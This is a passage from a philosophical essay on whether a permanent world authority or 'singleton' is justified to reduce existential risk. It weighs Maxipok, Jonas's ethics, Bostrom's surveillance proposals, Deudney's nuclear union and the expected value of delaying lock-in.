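The revised rule would then treat the same regime as a catastrophe in a safe world and a rescue in a dangerous one, which seems reasonable. But it still goes wrong in the other direction. If the open world had a 1% chance of survival, the rule would approve a singleton worth 0.005, half the open world's expected value. It would also approve the singleton worth 0.11 for a tiny gain in safety. The revision does limit these errors, because anything the rule approves keeps at least a tenth of the expected value.

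Greaves gives a further reason not to measure potential by the best future that remains possible, a reading Ord considers. She imagines a totalitarian world regime that will very probably last until humanity dies out, with a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The best possible future is still possible, so potential on this reading has hardly fallen, yet the takeover is surely a catastrophe. If the regime is worth 0.05 and its overthrow would restore a future worth 1, the expected value is about 0.06. If potential were measured by the best possible future instead, the founders of a singleton could satisfy Maxipok by leaving a tiny chance of overthrow.

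Bostrom's wording also requires the loss to be permanent. Greaves tests this requirement by imagining a sadist who creates an enormous number of people this century and tortures them, after which life goes back to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of value is as great as in extinction, but it is not permanent. A rule that counts only permanent losses would therefore allow any amount of suffering at the founding of a singleton, provided that the suffering ended.

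Some losses may be hard to express as a percentage. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that genocide threatens the whole species because its perpetrators want to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human. It argues that this fits Bostrom's definition. If so, a singleton that wiped out a people or a culture would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone else lived well. MacAskill and Assadi count the loss of cultural diversity in the Strong World Government case as part of a 5% loss, which might then greatly understate how serious it is.

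### Survival as the condition of every other good

Justice, knowledge and happiness are impossible if everyone is dead, and this is the most natural defence of putting survival first. But it doesn't give survival absolute priority. The expected value of the future is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of a surviving future, so it is zero if either is zero. A future with nothing good in it is no better than an empty one. If survival matters because of the goods it allows, then a loss of those goods has to count against a policy that makes survival more likely.

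A better version of the defence is that survivors can correct mistakes. A society that wrongly permits slavery may abolish it later if it survives. Bostrom similarly argues in his 2013 paper that people may be badly confused about what is valuable, so they should preserve and improve their ability to recognise value and steer towards it. Preventing existential catastrophes preserves that ability.

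Survival seemed so important because it gives a civilisation the chance to correct its moral errors, and permanent lock-in removes that chance. Suppose two civilisations, one open and one locked in, share a moral error that halves the value of each century. People in the open civilisation have a 5% chance per century of correcting the error for good, so it lasts about 20 centuries on average. If both civilisations survive for 1,000 centuries, the open one achieves an average of 99% of the possible value, and the locked-in one achieves 50%.

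The argument is weaker if people also lose what they have learned. If there is a 5% chance per century of correcting the error and a 5% chance of falling back into it, the open civilisation holds the correct view about half the time, and a surviving century is worth 0.75 on average. Locking in the error still gives 0.5, but locking in the correct view would give 1. A founder with more than an even chance of having the right view would improve the average by locking it in. This doesn't rescue premise 4, though, because the hazard-rate argument is supposed to work when the singleton's values are worse.

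People can't rely on noticing a bad lock-in before it is too late. In Greaves's case *Secret lock-in*, a dictatorship has taken permanent control with the help of AI, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else organises resistance and reasonably hopes to win. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and that a later discovery would only reveal it. A singleton that its founders presented as a trial could also be permanent without most people knowing.

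Max-PS has a defence that avoids this problem, but it doesn't suit the hazard-rate argument. MacAskill and Assadi connect the rule with what they call *persistence skepticism*, the view that only extinction has lasting effects. On this view, the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes of values eventually fade, so survival is the only thing anyone can secure for the distant future. If this were true, accepting a tyranny to avoid extinction would make sense, because people would eventually recover from the tyranny.

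But if every dictatorship fades, nobody can build a permanent singleton, and most of the promised safety disappears. If someone can build one, persistence skepticism is false and Max-PS loses this support. MacAskill and Assadi reject persistence skepticism and think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

### Jonas on staking humanity

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas defended a principle that sounds like an absolute survival rule. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he held that nobody may ever stake the "existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). Under this principle, a gain in comfort or wealth can't justify such a gamble. He reasoned that human power over the world grows while the ability to foresee its results shrinks. He also tried to show why humanity ought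 to exist at all, and that argument is the main subject of *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a thesis on his work.

The word "essence" makes Jonas's principle different from a rule about the number of survivors. As stated in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung* (Theis, 2019), the principle is that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of "true life on earth". A population that survived for a million years without freedom or responsibility might not satisfy it. In the table of lock-ins, the principle would probably exclude the futures worth 0.05 and −0.5, and might exclude the one worth 0.5, depending on what the regime had taken away.

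Jonas's ban on staking humanity's existence or essence also gives no clear answer when every option risks one or the other. An open world risks existence every century, while founding a singleton risks it once and may permanently damage the essence. Jonas advised giving more weight to predictions of doom than to predictions of hope, but that doesn't settle the choice when both options come with predictions of doom.

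According to *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen 2014), Jonas thought that an ecological crisis might call for severe austerity, and he raised the possibility that only a benign tyranny could impose it. He also mentioned Plato's "noble lie", a deception that rulers practise for the public good, but he called mass deception a dangerous game. Critics have accused him of favouring an ecological dictatorship.

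Dinneen defends Jonas by reading these passages as warnings, meant to frighten people into changing their habits voluntarily before force became the only way to change them. On this reading, tyranny is part of the disaster that people should act now to avoid. Marianna Gensabella Furnari, whose criticism Dinneen reports, finds the appeal to a noble lie self-contradictory because it uses coercion to impose a responsibility that ought to come from freedom. Her objection is stronger against a permanent singleton than against an emergency government, which might return that responsibility to its citizens. Jonas does not support the full hazard-rate argument on either reading.

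### Moral disagreement and rules of thumb

Another defence is that people can share the goal of survival even if they disagree about everything else. Rival governments may never agree on religion, liberty or property, but they could agree not to destroy the world. They would have to settle less to apply maxipok than to calculate expected value, because maxipok only requires them to agree on which outcomes are disastrous.

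The agreement is not universal. Greaves lists several views on which early extinction might not be very bad, or even bad at all. Some people think morality is about making existing people better off, not creating more people. Others give preventing suffering much greater weight than happiness, and some think humans do so much harm to animals that the world would be better without them. She notes that people with these views would still probably regard a totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. By their standards, a survival-first rule would put preventing extinction ahead of preventing something worse.

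People who agree about preventing extinction can still disagree about a permanent order, because any such order must have particular values. Suppose two powers each value extinction at 0, a surviving open world at 0.9, a world under their own values at 1, and a world under the other's values at 0.05. Both want humanity to survive. But by expected value, neither should accept the other's singleton, even if it were certain to survive, unless the open world's chance of surviving is below about 5.6%. A shared wish to survive therefore supports treaties and safer laboratories more readily than permanent rule by one side.

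Bostrom's own defence is more modest: he offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. It should be judged by whether people who follow it do better overall than people who follow some other rule they could actually use. One counterexample about a world government doesn't show that they do worse. A charity deciding which laboratory safety project to fund, for example, may be right to consider only how much each project reduces existential risk, since none of them would make the surviving future noticeably worse.

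MacAskill and Assadi suggest a wider rule, that people should work on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. The Strong World Government decision qualifies, since it changes that value by about 4%. Their rule would draw attention to the loss that Maxipok leaves out, but it doesn't determine which option to choose. It also requires estimates of value that people may find harder to agree on.

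Maxipok is a rule of thumb, and it should carry little weight in the choice of a permanent singleton. In a passage quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if their quality varies continuously. The hazard-rate argument is about a future of intermediate quality, where he expected the concept to be less useful. The choice would also be unique and irreversible, which is a reason to work through the actual risks and losses. The forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that assumptions that began as heuristics have become fixed in the vocabulary of existential risk and draw people away from expected value. Premise 4 would be an extreme case of this, because it would turn a guide for ordinary choices into a reason to give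 up all later ones.

### Whether any life is better than none

One could object that this gives too much weight to lost value. If people under the singleton have lives worth living, they are better off than if nobody existed. A person in a dull and unfree society may still love their family and enjoy their work, and would not wish that someone had chosen extinction to spare them that life.

This reply is right when extinction is the only alternative. But the usual alternative is a chance of a better future, and the singleton must then be good enough to justify giving up that chance. The reply also doesn't support accepting a future worth −0.5, in which lives are on balance worse than nothing.

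A singleton worth 0.05 might contain as many people as the open world but with lives barely worth living, or a twentieth as many people with excellent lives. Many people would find the small, happy population much easier to accept, because nobody in it has anything to complain about. But if it is no loss that the other people never exist in that case, it is harder to explain why it would be such a great loss that future people never exist after extinction. Extinction would still be bad for those who died in it and for the hopes of people alive now, but these reasons give less support to a rule meant to fill thousands of future centuries.

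The remaining reply is that people may reasonably be more cautious than expected value recommends. They can give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome without ignoring quality. One way to model this, for futures that are not worse than nothing, is to score each option by

P × q^(1/n)

where P is the chance of survival, q is the value of the surviving future, and n is the degree of caution. When n is 1, this is expected value. As n grows, q^(1/n) approaches 1 for every positive q, so the score comes closer and closer to the bare chance of survival. A pure survival rule is the limit of this scale.

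In the original Strong World Government case, the open world scores 0.99. With n at 2, the world government scores 0.975, so even a fairly cautious person would refuse it. The world government becomes the better choice only when n is above about 5.1. But someone with n at 6 would also prefer any certain future worth more than 1.6% of a good one to a gamble with equal chances of the good one and extinction. Anyone who finds that preference unacceptable can't use this kind of caution to justify the world government.

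## Ending the risk without fixing values, or fixing them later

The hazard-rate argument presents a choice between an open world that stays dangerous and a singleton whose values never change. Humanity may be able to avoid both. It could create an authority that prevents catastrophe and leaves everything else alone. Humanity could also delay any permanent order until it has better values to build in.

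### An authority that only prevents catastrophe

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom imagined a machine that guarantees security and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. It is the purest example of a limited authority. He warned against assuming that every singleton would behave like a large human bureaucracy, rigid, inefficient and inclined to expand its own powers. A limited singleton would need permanent supremacy and a permanent ban on a short list of acts, such as building weapons that could end civilisation. Religion, property, family life and local government could go on changing. If this worked, q might be close to 1, and accepting the argument would no longer mean accepting much worse values.

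*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes two powers needed to end the risk. One is policing reliable enough to stop any person or small group from doing something that a very large majority strongly condemns. The other is global governance able to settle disputes between states when failure would devastate civilisation. Neither has to cover anything else. But Bostrom adds that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone in an emergency would be sufficient. Such a superpower could impose other things too, so giving these powers a limited purpose doesn't guarantee that whoever holds them will be limited to it.

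The policing could be extremely intrusive. Bostrom illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Computers analyse the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both people and machines watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

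Even a short list of forbidden acts involves value judgements. Bostrom considers a country that refuses to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy. If one person there could start a pandemic that killed billions, he argues, other states would have good reason to complain, as they would about a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He also expects that if easily made bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. The acceptable number of innocent prisoners is a moral question, and a permanent authority's answer might never be revised.

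The authority would have to make much broader judgements if it had to prevent every existential catastrophe and not only extinction, because it would have to decide which societies waste humanity's potential. A defender can reply that the authority should stop only what nearly everyone condemns. That rule covers someone who wants to release a plague, but it doesn't settle what to do about an experiment that most experts consider safe and a few consider fatal.

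The same surveillance could help a despot suppress a rebellion, or an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. Bostrom's main reply is "structured transparency", a design in which several independent bodies must approve the system's use and each official sees only the information needed for the task. Such safeguards can also hinder prevention. Suppose five bodies must all approve a search. If each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all five are corrupt is 1 in 100,000. But if each also has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing a necessary search, the search goes ahead only 59% of the time. If three approvals are enough, necessary searches go ahead 99% of the time, but the chance that a corrupt majority can misuse the system rises to 0.9%.

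Bostrom also suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. They might not be able to wait for a clear warning, because instructions for a new weapon could spread within days and a reliable system would take years to build. He admits this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could turn the system on. He answers that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. That may be true, but almost any founder could make the same argument for their own project.

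A pure survival rule also excludes any limit on the authority that reduces safety, however slightly. Suppose a limited authority has a hazard rate of 0.1% per century and a relative value of 0.95, while a more intrusive one has a hazard rate of 0.01% and a relative value of 0.5. The limited authority has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries and the intrusive one a 90% chance, so the intrusive one is better under the survival rule. The limited authority has the higher expected value over that period, at 600 good centuries compared with 476, but the intrusive one has the higher expected value if there is no fixed horizon.

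### Deudney's union without a world state

Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, describes how early supporters of a world state reached an impasse. Some, the "minimal world federalists", wanted a state whose only power was a monopoly of nuclear weapons. Supporters of a world state knew it might become a despotism and proposed many checks and balances, but none seemed strong enough to rely on.

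Deudney's solution is a union in which nobody has nuclear weapons ready to use, including the union itself. It has four main parts:

1. States make an inventory of all the world's plutonium and enriched uranium, which would roughly fill a school gymnasium, and stop producing plutonium.
2. They dismantle their weapons but keep the means to rebuild some of them at isolated, heavily defended sites. The sites are alike in every member state, and the members monitor one another's.
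3. More than one authority has to agree before a state can use nuclear weapons. States change their constitutions in parallel to require this, and leaders who break the rules can face criminal trial.
4. States open their weapons tests and laboratories to one another, so that secret research doesn't start the next arms race.

These measures would greatly increase the time between deciding to use nuclear weapons and being able to use them. Deterrence would weaken but persist, because an attacker would know that its victims could rebuild their weapons.

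The ban, the inspections and people's understanding of why they matter would all have to last. Deudney wants schools to teach what nuclear war would do and leaders to take regular oaths to the union. He also suggests an occasional test explosion, with the responsible officials sitting as close as is minimally safe. The members' laws, economies and values could all change, and the union's constitution would give any member the right to withdraw. The union is not a singleton, because it has no single agency at the top. If it worked, it would be a way for an open world to become safer by itself.

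Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that the union would either fail or turn into a state. Nuclear weapons are easy to hide, and even a few could decide a conflict, so no power would disarm unless it was nearly certain that the others had too. Only a body that could inspect every country and overpower any violator could provide that assurance.

Craig supports this with the history of 1946, when the United States considered giving control of its atomic materials to a United Nations agency. After the discovery of Soviet spies, President Truman and his advisers feared that the Soviet Union would secretly build a bomb, and the American military chiefs held that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was not good enough. The revised offer, the Baruch Plan, let the United States keep its bombs until inspections were in place and removed the Soviet veto over punishment for violations.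 Stalin saw this as American rule under another name. Craig expects Russia and China to see Deudney's union the same way, because he thinks only the United States could lead it. He concludes that ending the nuclear danger requires a world state with a monopoly on weapons of war, and that people should work out how to stop it from becoming a tyranny.

The defended sites would make cheating less of a worry, because a state with a few hidden bombs would gain less if its rivals could rebuild theirs. It would still have a dangerous advantage until they did. Deudney also argues that a world body would have no foreign enemies and so would not need the military apparatus that makes ordinary states powerful. Craig replies that this holds only if every major power joins, because until then it would have to stay armed against those outside it.

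Recent history gives reason to doubt that such a union would last. Deudney credits ideas like his with shaping the arms reductions that Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan negotiated at the end of the Cold War. Since then, the United States has withdrawn from several landmark treaties, and its relations with Russia have become as bad as in the worst days of the Cold War. Deudney blames the states for failing to maintain the agreements, rather than arms control itself. But a union that depends on its members to maintain it will face many such failures over thousands of centuries.

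The union would also deal mainly with nuclear weapons. Nuclear materials are scarce and give off detectable radiation, whereas someone could grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample. If the total hazard rate is 1% per century and nuclear war accounts for a tenth of it, ending that danger would raise the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries from 0.004% to only 0.012%. Open laboratories could help with other weapons, but they would have to reveal what small groups are doing as well as what governments are doing.

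### If people can dissolve the authority

A right to dissolve a security authority protects people if the authority turns bad, but dissolving it reduces safety as much as any other collapse. The table extends the earlier example of a singleton that is perfectly safe until it collapses into an open world with a 1% hazard rate.

| Chance of dissolution per century | Survival over 100 centuries | Survival over 1,000 centuries |
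|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 91.4% |
| 0.1% | 96.5% | 40.9% |
| 1% | 73.6% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 40.7% | 0.005% |
| No authority | 36.6% | 0.004% |

An authority with a 1% chance of dissolution per century doubles the chance of lasting 100 centuries, but hardly helps anyone to last 1,000.

The loss is much smaller if people can restore the authority. Suppose that over 1,000 centuries they dissolve it several times and spend a total of 50 centuries without it. Their chance of survival is then 60%. If they spend only ten centuries without it, their chance is 90%. So people could keep the right to dissolve the authority if they were able and willing to restore it quickly. But a state that armed itself in the meantime might refuse to rejoin.

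### The price of waiting

The other way to avoid fixing bad values is to wait. Suppose humanity could found a perfectly safe singleton today with relative value q, or wait D centuries and found one with a higher relative value, q′. If the open world's hazard rate is h, humanity has a (1 − h)^D chance of surviving the wait. Over a very long future, waiting has the higher expected value when

(1 − h)^D × q′ > q

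At a hazard rate of 1% per century, waiting one century is worthwhile if it raises relative value by more than about 1%, and waiting ten centuries is worthwhile if it raises it by more than about 11%. At one in six per century, waiting even one century requires a gain of more than 20%. Jebari and Adler similarly argue that the longer world governance takes to emerge, the more time there is for extinction.

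The formula doesn't count the benefit of spending the wait in the open world, where life is better than it would be under the singleton. Counting it makes little difference. If q is 0.8 and the horizon is 1,000 centuries, the gain needed for a ten-century wait falls from 10.6% to 10.4%.

The opportunity to found a singleton might also lapse. A power with a technological lead may lose it, and Bostrom notes that wider use of cryptography may make it harder to form singletons that depend on strong central control. If the chance of a lapse is w per century, and an open world that has missed its opportunity is worth almost nothing by comparison, the left side of the inequality must be multiplied by (1 − w)^D. The table gives the minimum gain in relative value that makes waiting worthwhile.

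| Hazard rate (h) | Chance of a lapse (w) | 1 century | 5 centuries | 10 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1% | 5% | 11% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 11% | 22% |
| 1% | 10% | 12% | 78% | 217% |
| 1 in 6 | 0 | 20% | 149% | 519% |
| 1 in 6 | 10% | 33% | 321% | 1,676% |

A lapse matters less if the open world might become safe by itself. In the third row, a one-century wait requires a gain of 12%. If the open world would still have a 60% chance of lasting safety after a lapse, and q is 0.8, the required gain falls to 4%.

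The best wait depends on how fast values improve. Suppose a singleton founded today would have a relative value of 0.5, and each century of open debate removes 5% of the remaining shortfall. The first century raises relative value to 0.525, a gain of 5%, and later gains are smaller. At a hazard rate of 1%, expected value is highest after a wait of 22 centuries, when relative value has reached 0.84. The risk of extinction during the wait is 20%, but expected value still rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the hazard rate is one in six, even the first century's gain is too small to justify waiting.

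A pure survival rule would never allow such a wait, however large the gain in value. Suppose the singleton available today is certain to survive and has a relative value of 0.1, while one founded a century from now would have a relative value of 1. If the hazard rate is 0.001% per century, waiting makes the expected value almost ten times as high. But it also lowers the chance of survival from 100% to 99.999%, so the survival rule requires choosing today's singleton. Maxipok leads to the same choice, unless today's singleton is bad enough to count as a catastrophe.

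The survival rule allows waiting to make the transition safer. For example, if a delay would reduce the transition risk from 10% to 5%, the rule allows a wait of up to five centuries at a hazard rate of 1% per century.

Expected value and the survival rule can therefore imply different times for founding a singleton, even when both imply founding one eventually. Suppose the open world has a permanent hazard rate of 1% per century, and waiting ten centuries would raise the singleton's relative value from 0.5 to 0.75. The expected value is 0.5 if humanity founds the singleton now, 0.68 if it waits, and close to zero if it never founds one. Humanity should wait if it is maximising expected value, but under the survival rule it should found the worse singleton immediately.

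### Postponing lock-in or improving it

*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends both delaying lock-in and making it better if it happens. To delay it, the paper suggests slowing AGI development through international agreements or limits on computing power. It also suggests a temporary ban on settling or claiming resources in space, and clauses requiring states to reauthorise major treaties, particularly those on digital rights and space resources.

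Regular reauthorisation would be risky for a security authority. If states voted on it every ten years and had a 99% chance of renewing it each time, the chance of dissolution would be almost 10% per century, and the authority would add very little to long-term survival. To have even a 41% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries, it would need a 99.99% chance of renewal at each vote. But if a treaty on property in space expired, banned weapons would not necessarily return. Reauthorisation clauses are therefore better suited to rules about how people live than to a ban on weapons that could end civilisation.

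Delay helps only if people use the time well. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill supports a long reflection, a period in which reason, empathy and debate would guide humanity's values before anyone took a step that might lock those values in. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objects that if moral progress is a random walk and present values are unusually good by luck, a thousand years of reflection might make them worse. MacAskill replies that moral progress generally isn't random, because good arguments affect what people believe, though he thinks their effect is weak.

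Patel's objection can change the answer. If a ten-century wait is equally likely to raise relative value from 0.5 to 0.75 or leave it unchanged, waiting is worthwhile at a hazard rate of 1%, with an expected value of 0.57. But if the bad outcome is a fall to 0.3, the expected value of waiting is 0.47, and acting now is better.

A limited security authority would make the period of reflection safer. If it reduced the hazard rate from 1% to 0.1%, a ten-century wait would need to produce a gain of only 1%, instead of 11%, to be worthwhile. In the example where debate removes 5% of the shortfall each century, the optimal wait would grow from 22 centuries to 64. But the authority might refuse to step down, or might influence the debate to favour its own survival.

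Improving lock-in need not take extra time. MacAskill and Assadi want to spread power within the institutions that will govern AGI, so that no single country or company dominates them. They also want to encourage moral reflection, perhaps with AI's help, and to have humble, morally motivated people design any lasting institutions, rather than ideologues or potential dictators. If such efforts raised a singleton's relative value from 0.5 to 0.6 without delaying it or making it less safe, they would increase its expected value by 20%. Even someone who puts survival first and uses value only to break ties could support them.

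MacAskill makes a similar suggestion in his book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, people should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). A writer in the magazine Prospect interprets this as a proposal to secure "meta-values", which encourage reason and moral exploration without fixing the answer to any particular moral question.

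A permanent commitment to exploration would still exclude some ways of life. A community that believed it had found the final truth could not organise the whole world around it. Crooked Timber also criticises MacAskill for paying too little attention to conscience. Even so, the commitment would probably lose much less value than a fixed creed, because people could still correct most of their mistakes. It would have to exempt the rules that keep humanity safe, or people might eventually decide to abandon them.
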